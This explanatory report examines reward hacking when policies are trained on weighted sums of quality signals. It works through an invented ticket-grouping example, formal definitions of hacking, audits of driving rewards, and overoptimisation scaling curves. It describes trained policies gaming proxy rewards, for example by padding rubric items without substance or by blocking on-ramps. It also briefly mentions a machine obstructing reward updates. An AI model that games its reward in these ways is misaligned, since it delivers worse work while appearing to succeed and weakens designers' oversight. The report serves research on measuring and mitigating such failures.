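# Reward hacking when a policy is trained on a weighted sum of quality scores

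## What is a composite reward, and what counts as hacking it?

Reward hacking is a failure of machine-learning systems in which training raises a system's score while its outputs get worse by the standard its designers care about. The usual example is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives this example along with an institutional one, in which universities turned away their most qualified applicants to look more selective. The pattern is often called Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

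Most of the theory deals with one imperfect score, but designers often add several together. They may score a language model on correctness, format and brevity, or a document-sorting program on tidy groups, fitting headings and a sensible group size. The total can rise while the outputs get worse, sometimes partly because of how the scores are combined.

### Policies, rewards and signals

A policy is the system being trained, which assigns a probability to each output it could produce. A reward is a number that the training process attaches to an output. In each round of training, the policy produces outputs, a scoring procedure grades them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the simple example of a thermostat that earns 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches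 the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds it learns to heat the room when it is cold and stop when it is warm, although nobody programmed that rule. The standard loop for language models is shorter, because the policy receives one prompt, writes one complete answer, and gets one reward for the whole answer.

The reward is rarely what designers want, which this report calls the true quality of an output. Human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*), and properties such as truthfulness have no simple formula. Designers therefore use signals, which are measurable scores that each stand in for some aspect of quality. Papers also call a signal a channel, dimension, component or criterion, and they call any reward that stands in for true quality a proxy.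 A held-out measure is an estimate of true quality that designers keep out of the reward and use only for checking.

### Adding the signals up

An update needs one number per output, since it has to establish which of two outputs did better. The common way to get from k signals to one number is a weighted sum:

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wk·rk

Here r1 to rk are the signals, w1 to wk are weights that the designers fix in advance, and R is the composite reward. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the practice to the many dimensions of response quality. In the typical pairings described in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026), a checker tests whether an answer is correct while a second signal scores its format, length or style, or unit tests check a program while another term rewards speed. The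 need predates language models. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to cover arrival time, comfort and traffic law. Designers would have to weigh these against each other, although several are hard to measure.

The weights determine how much gain on one signal offsets a loss on another. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 on one signal offsets a loss of 0.1 on another, whatever the signals' current values. If w1 is twice w2, the same gain on the first signal offsets a loss of 0.2 on the second. A weighted sum cannot treat any loss as too large to offset.

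### Twelve support tickets

A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. All its figures are invented. A support desk has twelve tickets about three problems, four tickets for each problem. A policy sorts the tickets into groups and gives each group a heading. Its reward has three signals, each between 0 and 1:

- Cohesion is the average similarity between the tickets in a group, averaged over the groups. A group with a single ticket counts as 1.
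- Alignment is the fit between a group and its heading, again averaged over the groups. (The word has nothing to do here with AI alignment.)
- Size is 1 − |mean group size − 4| / 4, which is highest when the groups hold four tickets on average.

In the example, true quality is the F1 score on pairs of tickets. Twelve tickets form 66 pairs, of which 18 belong together because they concern the same problem. Precision is the share of the pairs grouped by the policy that belong together, and recall is the share of the 18 that the policy grouped. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and counts as 0 when the policy grouped no pairs. Computing F1 requires someone who knows the right answer for every ticket, so it cannot serve as the everyday reward. The desk could sort a sample by hand and use F1 on that sample as a held-out measure.

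| Grouping | Cohesion | Alignment | Size | Equal-weight mean | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grouping | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Twelve single tickets | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0 |
| One group of ten and two single tickets, from different problems | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Groups by shared wording, each mixing the problems 2-1-1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.17 |

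The groups based on shared wording have the highest composite and get 3 of the 18 pairs right. The group of ten is second, with 12 of its 45 pairs correct, and the correct grouping is third.

A textbook would call cohesion and size internal criteria, because they depend only on the grouping and need no right answers. *Evaluation of clustering*, a page from a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook, cautions that good scores on an internal criterion do not necessarily mean that the grouping is useful. It also describes the single-ticket loophole in purity, a measure that does use right answers. Purity is the share of documents that belong to the majority class of their group, so it equals 1 when every document has its own group.

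### Compensation and common error

The wrong groupings in the table do not all go wrong in the same way, and the difference decides which remedies have a chance.

The single tickets rely on compensation, in which a high score on one signal makes up for a low score on another. They score 0.75 lower than the correct grouping on size, but 0.30 higher on cohesion and 0.20 higher on alignment. With equal weights they still score lower overall, at 0.72 against 0.80, but the margin depends on the weights. If cohesion and alignment count 0.4 each and size 0.2, the single tickets score 0.81 and the correct grouping 0.76. The twelve useless groups score higher than the three correct ones whenever size carries less than a quarter of the weight and the rest is split evenly. The low size score is visible whatever the weights, and a different rule for combining the scores could use it. Judging each output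 by its lowest signal, for example, gives the correct grouping 0.70 and the single tickets 0.25.

The other two groupings have no low score to act on. They beat the correct grouping on cohesion and alignment and equal it on size. This is common error, a mistake that several or all signals share, so that a bad output scores well on each of them. Raising the correct grouping's cohesion from 0.70 to 0.85 and its alignment from 0.70 to 0.80 gives the row for shared wording. Under any rule that never lowers the total when a signal rises, the correct grouping can therefore at best tie. This holds for a sum with any positive weights, a product (0.49 against 0.68) or the lowest score (0.70 against 0.80). Minimum standards do not help either, since the wrong groupings pass every minimum that the correct one passes. To separate them, the desk needs information that the three signals do not contain,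 or some limit on how far training may move the policy.

Signals can share an error for different reasons. In the groups by shared wording, cohesion and alignment both respond to surface vocabulary. Customers with different problems may use the same phrases, and a heading made from those phrases fits the group well. With the group of ten, the signals share an error because all three are averages over groups. The ten tickets have an average similarity of only 0.40, but the two single tickets count as 1 each, so the average over groups is (0.40 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.80. Groups of ten, one and one also average exactly four tickets. In a sense, compensation happens here too, but within each signal before the signals are added, so no choice of weights can prevent it.

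According to Wang and colleagues, the general condition for this is that a scoring procedure compresses many features of an output into a few numbers, so quite different outputs can receive the same score. Their example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument that get the same score from a flawed evaluator. If several evaluators share the flaw, they will all score the fabricated argument as highly as the proof.

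### From a number to a changed policy

The scores in the table affect the policy only through training. A widely used training method for language models is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, the current policy produces a group of answers, 64 in that paper. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If a group consists of the four groupings in the table and the reward is the equal-weight mean, the advantages are about +1.02 for shared wording, +0.76 for the group of ten, −0.25 for the correct grouping and −1.52 for the single tickets. The update therefore makes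 the correct grouping less probable. If the policy had produced only the correct grouping and the single tickets, the same reward would have made the correct grouping more probable, so the effect depends on which bad outputs the policy already sometimes produces.

Most training of this kind also holds the policy near its starting point, the reference policy, which is the policy as it was before this round of training. The usual device is a KL penalty, and the quantity to maximise becomes

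expected R − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over π's outputs of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours outputs that were rare before. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started, as Lambert explains, and a smaller one leaves more freedom to chase reward; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. For the tickets, let an invented reference policy produce the correct grouping 60% of the time, single tickets 36%, and each of the other two groupings 2%. Its average composite is 0.77 and its average true quality 0.61. A policy that always grouped by wording would gain 0.11 in composite and pay β × log(1/0.02), or 3.9 β. At β = 0.04 the charge is 0.16, more than the gain. At β = 0.02 it is 0.08, and the move pays. The penalty depends only on how rare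 an output was, so a brilliant grouping that the reference policy produced 2% of the time would cost exactly as much.

### Two definitions of hacking

Reward hacking is hard to define, although people tend to recognise it when they see it, as Laidlaw (2025) remarked in a short talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*. Two formal definitions matter most here, and they classify some real cases differently.

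Skalse and colleagues define a property of two reward functions. Write J1(π) for the average reward that policy π earns under the first function and J2(π) for its average under the second. The two functions are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′).

In other words, switching from one policy to the other raises the score on one function and lowers it on the other. The ticket reward meets this condition because switching from "always the correct grouping" to "always group by wording" raises the composite from 0.80 to 0.88 and lowers true quality from 1.00 to 0.17.

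Their main result is that almost every pair of reward functions is hackable. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their outputs with any probabilities, a pair is unhackable only if one of the functions gives every policy the same value or if both rank all policies identically. This is because a policy can mix outputs, and the average score of a mixture depends on the spacing between the scores as well as their order. Suppose a proxy ranks the four groupings correctly, giving 1.00 to the correct one, 0.90 to the group of ten, 0.17 to shared wording and 0 to single tickets. Always producing the group of ten earns 0.90 by this proxy and has a true quality of 0.38. Choosing with equal probability between the correct grouping and the single tickets earns 0.50 and has a true quality of 0.50. The proxy puts these two policies in the wrong order even though it ranks the individual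 outputs correctly. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result when only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy are considered, and when only almost deterministic policies are.

When the set of policies is finite, however, non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist. The paper's example is a robot that cleans some combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each room cannot be hacked. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy can be hacked, because it gives 2 points for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning the kitchen, while their true values are 2.5 and 3. Each part of the proxy is measured perfectly, so the equal weights alone cause this reversal.

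Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats the two functions symmetrically, so a policy with a low proxy score and high true quality counts as evidence of hackability even if training would never produce it. They also stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues raise two objections. If someone trains a policy on the exact negative of true quality, the outputs get worse, as the first definition requires, but nobody would call this hacking, because the reward was never a reasonable proxy. A definition should also say how bad outputs must be to count as hacking, since training on a decent proxy may yield mediocre outputs that nobody would call bad. They address both objections with a reference policy, which their paper at first called the base policy. It represents the behaviour that designers had in mind, or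 had data about, when they built the reward. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with true quality over what the reference policy does. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy ends with lower true quality than the reference policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic example shows both halves of the definition. In a simulator, a few autonomous cars regulate the flow among many human drivers. The designers want short commutes and reward average speed, which is sensible because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving. When trained on this reward, the autonomous cars block the highway's on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then runs freely, but the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The true reward falls from about −2,300 under the reference policy to about −57,000. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same breakdown in four other environments,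 including a simulated insulin controller and a language model trained on a learned reward.

The ticket reward fits this definition too. Under the reference policy described above, the composite's correlation with true quality is about 0.81, because that policy mostly produces correct groupings and single tickets, and the composite ranks those two correctly. When training ends with the policy grouping tickets by shared wording, true quality falls from 0.61 to 0.17. The correlation held for outputs that the trained policy no longer produces.

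The definitions differ in several cases. The first counts the negated reward as hacking, and the second does not. The first also counts any loss of true quality during training. Suppose training lifts true quality from 0.61 to 0.80 and then lets it fall to 0.65 while the composite keeps rising. The composite now ranks the 0.65 policy above the 0.80 policy, which is hacking under the first definition. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it hacking, because the final policy still beats the reference policy. Their definition can also exclude a case because the reference policy is poor. If a desk's reference policy produced almost nothing but single tickets, grouping tickets by shared wording would be an improvement and so would not count as hacking.

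Conversely, the second definition can count a case as hacking when the first does not, because some policies have tied scores. An example uses size as the only signal and just the four policies that always produce one of the four groupings. Three of them score 1.00, and the single tickets, which also have the lowest true quality, score 0.25. No two policies are in reversed order, so size is unhackable over this set under the first definition. If the reference policy produces the correct grouping six times in ten and single tickets otherwise, size correlates perfectly with true quality under that policy. But a policy that always groups by wording gets the highest possible size score with a true quality of 0.17, against 0.60 for the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues as the less strict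 of the two, which is fair for most purposes. Practitioners can also come closer to checking it, since a held-out measure of the policy before and after training shows whether quality fell below where it began. The first definition is better for asking whether a reward could ever go wrong, and Li and colleagues build on it when they define multi-reward hacking as a reversal at the policy that maximises the composite.

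### Hacking or a trade-off

A drop in one signal does not by itself show reward hacking. Designers who reward both correctness and brevity presumably accept some loss of one for enough gain in the other, so a policy that trades them at the rate the designers want is behaving as intended. Both definitions allow such trades because they compare overall true quality.

Li and colleagues use a small model to show when optimising a composite reward counts as hacking. One behaviour always earns the secondary reward, say for brevity. The other aims at the main reward, say for correctness, and earns it with probability ρ. (Outputs that earn both rewards are equally likely under either behaviour and cancel out.) A sum with equal weights favours the first behaviour whenever ρ is below 1. If true quality is a weighted sum, with weight wP on the main goal and a smaller weight wA on the secondary one,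 this outcome is hacking exactly when ρ·wP > wA. With ρ = 0.9 and true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, ρ·wP is 0.81 and wA is 0.10, so the outcome is a clear case of hacking. With ρ = 0.5 and true weights of 0.6 and 0.4, ρ·wP is 0.30 and wA is 0.40, so the designers would have chosen the same short answers themselves. Calling an outcome hacking therefore requires some view of true quality, because the two cases can't be told apart from the reward curves.

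For the tickets, that commitment can be quite weak. A desk might care more about recall, because a missed duplicate means that two people work on the same fault, or more about precision, because a wrong match sends a customer the wrong reply. *Evaluation of clustering* gives a version of the F measure with a parameter that sets the weight between the two. The correct grouping has a precision and a recall of 1.00. The group of ten has a precision of 0.27 and a recall of 0.67, and the groups by shared wording have 0.17 on both. Because the correct grouping scores highest on both measures, every desk that cares about either will prefer it, whatever the weighting. Leaving each ticket on its own makes no wrong matches but finds no right ones, so it would suit only a desk with no use for groups.

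## Why does a weighted sum favour the signals that are cheapest to raise?

The reason lies partly in which output gets the highest score, regardless of how training proceeds. If wi and wj are the weights on signals i and j, a gain of wi/wj units on signal j offsets a loss of one unit on signal i, however low signal i already is and whatever the loss does to the output.

Two changes can therefore do equal damage to true quality but lower a score by different amounts. Suppose a policy splits each of the three correct ticket groups into two pairs. The size score falls from 1.00 to 0.50, and so does true quality, because only 6 of the 18 right pairs remain. If the policy then splits the pairs into single tickets, true quality falls by another 0.50, but the size score falls by only 0.25.

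The rates also depend on the scale used for each score. If the desk recorded size from 0 to 10 and kept its weights, size would count ten times as much as before. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) lists this sensitivity to scale as a fault of weighted sums, which it calls the dominant workaround when no single policy maximises every reward.

### Fixed pay and uneven cost

Raising signal i by one unit always adds its weight wi to the sum, but some signals are much harder to raise than others. Suppose an answer has limited room, and raising signal i by one unit takes up ci of it. The highest-scoring answer uses its room on the signal with the largest wi/ci until that signal reaches its maximum, then on the signal with the next largest ratio. If correctness takes ten times as much room per unit as format, it needs more than ten times the weight to come first.

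*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applies this reasoning to rubric rewards, which add up the weights of the checklist criteria that a judge model marks as met. If the policy meets criterion i with probability p_i, the expected reward is essentially a weighted sum of the p_i. In a medical answer, the right decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water may carry the same weight. The policy can easily add the reminder, but it can't reliably do the clinical reasoning that the decision requires.

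The same paper checked the incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, and adding a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the effects of the deletion and the added test are no larger than noise. An answer that drops the key advice but names one more item therefore scores higher than the original.

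A weighted sum can favour the signals that are easiest to raise even when every signal is accurate. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* points out that equal weights give the same total to a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format, even though the separate scores distinguish them.

### Reweighting the tickets

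Suppose the support desk cares most about tidy groups and fitting headings, so it sets the weights at 0.45 for cohesion, 0.45 for alignment and 0.10 for size.

| Grouping | Equal weights | Weights 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grouping | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Twelve single tickets | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0 |
| One group of ten and two single tickets | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
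| Groups by shared wording | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

The single tickets now score highest, and the correct grouping scores lowest. Relative to the correct grouping, the single tickets' low size score now lowers their composite by only 0.075, while their higher cohesion and alignment together raise it by 0.225.

Desk staff who noticed the problem would probably raise the weight on size. If the other two signals split the remaining weight equally, the groups based on shared wording replace the single tickets as the highest scorer once size has more than a seventh of the total weight. Those groups match or beat the correct grouping on every signal, so reweighting only changes which bad output scores highest.

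Reweighting did not help in the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* either. The untrained model scored 54.1 on physician-written criteria that the researchers kept out of the reward. It scored 26.0 after training on the additive reward and 25.3 after training with a reweighted rubric.

### Options that no weights select

A good output can lose at every setting of the weights even though no other output beats it on all signals. Suppose three outputs score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two signals. With weight w on the first signal and 1 − w on the second, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.45. One of the first two sums is always at least 0.5, so no weights select the balanced output. If the balanced output scored (0.55, 0.55), it would win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

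The general rule depends on the convex hull, which for points on a sheet of paper is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A weighted sum corresponds to a direction on the paper, and its highest-scoring point is the one furthest in that direction. With positive weights, that direction points towards higher scores on both signals, so the highest-scoring point is always on the band's outer side, facing away from (0, 0). In the example, this side is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the balanced output lies just below it, at the corner of the band nearest to (0, 0). *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), a paper on scheduling computing tasks for drones, gives a short proof that no choice of weights can select a point like this. Training a language model under a range of weights therefore searches only among the outputs on the outer side of the band.

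*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a mining company that can send its equipment to one of three places. Two of them each hold a single mineral, and the third holds both but less in total. The owner may prefer the third because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. If its deposits are small enough, no choice of weights on the two minerals will give it the highest weighted sum.

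The limit disappears for designers who care only about scores averaged over many outputs. A policy that produces (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) otherwise averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced output on both signals. The average scores that randomised policies can achieve always form a convex set, as *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) explains, so no good option lies in a dent where every weighted sum would miss it. Mixing does not help designers who need each output to be balanced, since each of the mixed policy's outputs scores zero on one signal. Roijers and colleagues note that choosing a patient's treatment at random may be inappropriate. A weighted sum also does not single out the mixture, because always producing (1, 0) scores just as well at equal weights.

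*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested this limit in small environments with deterministic choices. Methods using linear weights had trouble finding solutions in the dents, while a method that tracked all undominated options found most of them. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) addresses this limit by adjusting the weights during training.

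How much this matters depends on whether the signals conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which evolves the software around a language-model agent, found little conflict between its two objectives on a secure-coding benchmark. In early generations two versions were undominated, but in the last generation one version was best on both objectives, so any positive weights would have selected it.

### Attributes that the reward leaves out

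A quality that the reward omits has, in effect, a weight of zero, so a gain elsewhere raises the reward however much of that quality is lost. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so they cannot all increase without limit, and each has a lowest possible value. The person gives a machine a reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to maximize that reward.

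If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could still lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resource to raise a rewarded one, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the highest-scoring state gives about 7.07 to each of those two and nothing to the others. Moving from the even split to that state raises the reward from 10 to 14.1 but lowers utility from 20 to 14.1. In their simulations, utility eventually fell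 below its starting value whichever two attributes they rewarded.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, states that are far enough out in any direction must be either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce this second condition, as can attributes that become ever harder to raise. The theorem covers any continuous reward that rises with each attribute it includes, so the result does not depend on the reward being a sum.

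The support desk's reward has the same gap, because no signal records whether two tickets are about the same problem. The possible loss is limited, though, because F1 cannot fall below zero. Better engineering may not close such gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to contracts, which economists have long considered incomplete, and urges researchers to treat misspecified rewards as a fundamental problem.

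One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the machine leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If the reward matches the person's utility when those attributes are held constant, any gain in reward is also a gain in utility. But designers would then have to protect a large set of attributes that they never listed.

The other remedy is to keep updating the reward. At each step, the person rewards the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement as long as those attributes still bring more than the rest, provided the machine wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't obstruct the updates. If the machine could waste resources, it could do enormous harm to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in reward, and the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately.

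Using both remedies together leads to the best possible state. The reward then includes the attributes that matter most and least at the margin, everything else stays fixed, and the machine moves resources from the least valuable use to the most valuable. This requires the demanding assumptions of both remedies.

### What crash rate would a driving reward accept?

Published reward functions for driving contain some surprising trade-offs. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. For nine of those ten, they could estimate the total reward for a trip that reaches its destination, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked.

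Presumably everyone would rather leave a car parked than drive it towards a certain crash, but seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where ordinary road safety does not apply. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress. According to the auditors, it deducts 2 points for moving fully into the wrong lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, staying parked earns 0 points, while driving 500 metres and then crashing earns about 501: 500 for progress plus 3 for speed, minus 2 for entering the wrong lane. The deduction for damage cancels only a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

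The other two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk each would tolerate. They solved for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked score the same:

score(parked) = p · score(success) + (1 − p) · score(crash)

One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, deducts 0.01 every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. A successful crossing scores 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until time runs out −1. Trying to cross therefore scores the same on average as waiting when the probability of success is p = 0.83, or about five successful crossings for each crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, this break-even point is one crash every 0.11 km. For the other reward it is one crash every 1.02 km, which is still about 2,000 times the estimated crash rate of drunk American drivers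 aged 16 and 17.

These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but the gap is far too large for reasonable changes to close. A better defence of the low penalties is that a heavy penalty might teach an unskilled policy never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. Few of these weights seem to have come from a judgement about acceptable risk. The researchers behind eight of the papers told the auditors how they designed their rewards, and in all eight cases they had tuned a linear reward by trial and error until the policy behaved satisfactorily.

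### When weights express real preferences

One could reply that these designers simply chose bad weights. If the intersection reward deducted about 180,000 for a collision instead of 10, a policy that crashed about as often as the drunk teenagers would break even, and a larger penalty would require even safer driving.

Knox and colleagues accept that giving up some of one signal for more of another can raise overall utility when the signals measure outcomes the designers want and the weights are right. For example, a reward for saving fuel could discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but with a correct weight it rarely would, because avoiding a collision is worth so much more. This reasoning doesn't hold for signals that merely accompany good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, and 13 of the 19 papers included such a signal in the reward. It doesn't hold for the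 support desk either, because the desk's signals leave out what it cares about.

A weighted sum is easiest to justify when the things being added have prices. If a mine sells its minerals at market prices, as in another example from Roijers and colleagues, each extra kilo of a mineral is worth the same as the last, and the prices are the weights. The convex-hull limit then does no harm, because the options it excludes would not be the most valuable at any prices. Knox and colleagues suggest putting a monetary value on every aspect of driving, including the risk of death, for which the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020.

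That figure applies only to small changes in risk, and many weights are limited in a similar way. A rate that is right for small changes around current behaviour may be badly wrong for the large changes that optimisation produces. In the recommendation example, revenue and well-being trade one for one when both are at 5. Once revenue has reached 7 and well-being is close to zero, the resource that adds a little more revenue would add far more well-being.

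Some preferences cannot be expressed as a weighted sum. If a successful trip means arriving without a collision, neither arriving nor avoiding a collision has much value alone. Knox and colleagues also imagine two ride services, one that always drops its passengers halfway and one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both make the same average progress, but the auditors would choose the second. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) similarly argues that, for language models, a weighted sum cannot preserve priorities that no other gain should offset.

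Even where the right weights exist, people may be unable to state them in advance. Choosing weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which Roijers and colleagues consider much harder than choosing between actual alternatives. The effects of a weight are also hard to predict. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) note that doubling the reward for power output need not double the output. Engineers end up guessing, and so make trade-offs that someone else should decide, such as a government weighing hydropower against flood risk. Hayes and colleagues prefer to compute a range of policies and let the people responsible choose among them. They cite two studies of a controller for a mechanical clutch, which had to engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single combined reward and got acceptable results.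 The second compared the policies produced by several ways of combining the two goals, and some were better than the original.

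## Why does quality first rise and then fall during training?

Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and two of them matter most here.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so the highest scores partly reflect error as well as quality. For example, a basketball team that drafts players by height alone will get tall players, but probably not the best ones.

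In the extremal form, optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

The regressional form of Goodhart's law alone can't explain a fall in quality. Suppose a score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) points of quality. If the two variances are equal, quality rises by half a point on average for each point of score. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but more optimisation still improves it.

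### Curves for a single reward model

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation can go before it does harm. Human labels are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for human judgement. They used its verdicts on pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the proxies. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score followed

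R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, and

R(d) = d(α − β d) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

Here α controls the early rise and β the later fall (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, the peak comes at a quarter of the KL divergence at which the gain has disappeared. For reinforcement learning, the fraction is about 14%.

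Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They attribute the fall in gold score mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

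Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics reached its best gold score, 31.2%, near step 240. The gold score then fell while the proxy score rose to 72%.

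Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added a limit that depends on the preference data. In their model, the quality gain is at most proportional to the square root of the KL budget or of roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, whichever is smaller. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore raises the useful KL budget by only about 0.7 units. The predicted growth with the number of comparisons fitted their experiments well, although for the smallest proxy a logarithm without the square root fitted about equally well. They selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

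A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how long its reward will remain useful. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judge models for creative writing. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but they usually trained worse policies than judges that answered directly. With one reasoning judge, the policy's gold Elo, a rating based on pairwise comparisons, peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of that judge was at 542 at the same step. The reasoning and direct judges were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. These results cast doubt on an earlier suggestion by Gao and colleagues, who found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust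 to optimisation.

A signal's proxy point is its value when quality peaks. A composite score can have a proxy point for each of its signals, and designers may use these values as limits.

### A hard signal and an easy one

The curves don't identify which outputs replace the good ones. Li and colleagues answer this for a composite with the full version of their two-signal model, in which correctness, say, is harder to earn than brevity. Each signal is either 0 or 1. For a given prompt the policy chooses among three actions, which lead to these outcomes:

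| Action | Both signals | Main only | Secondary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Easy | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Main | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The compatibility η is the chance that an answer earns both signals. The main success rate ρ is the chance that an attempt at the main goal succeeds in the remaining cases.

Let f(main, secondary) be the rule that combines the signals, and suppose it treats them alike, so that f(0,1) = f(1,0). The expected composites are

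easy: η f(1,1) + (1 − η) f(1,0)

main: η f(1,1) + (1 − η)[ρ f(1,0) + (1 − ρ) f(0,0)]

The first term cancels, and the easy action comes out ahead by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)).

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1. The easy action does better because it always earns some reward, while an attempt at the main goal sometimes earns none.

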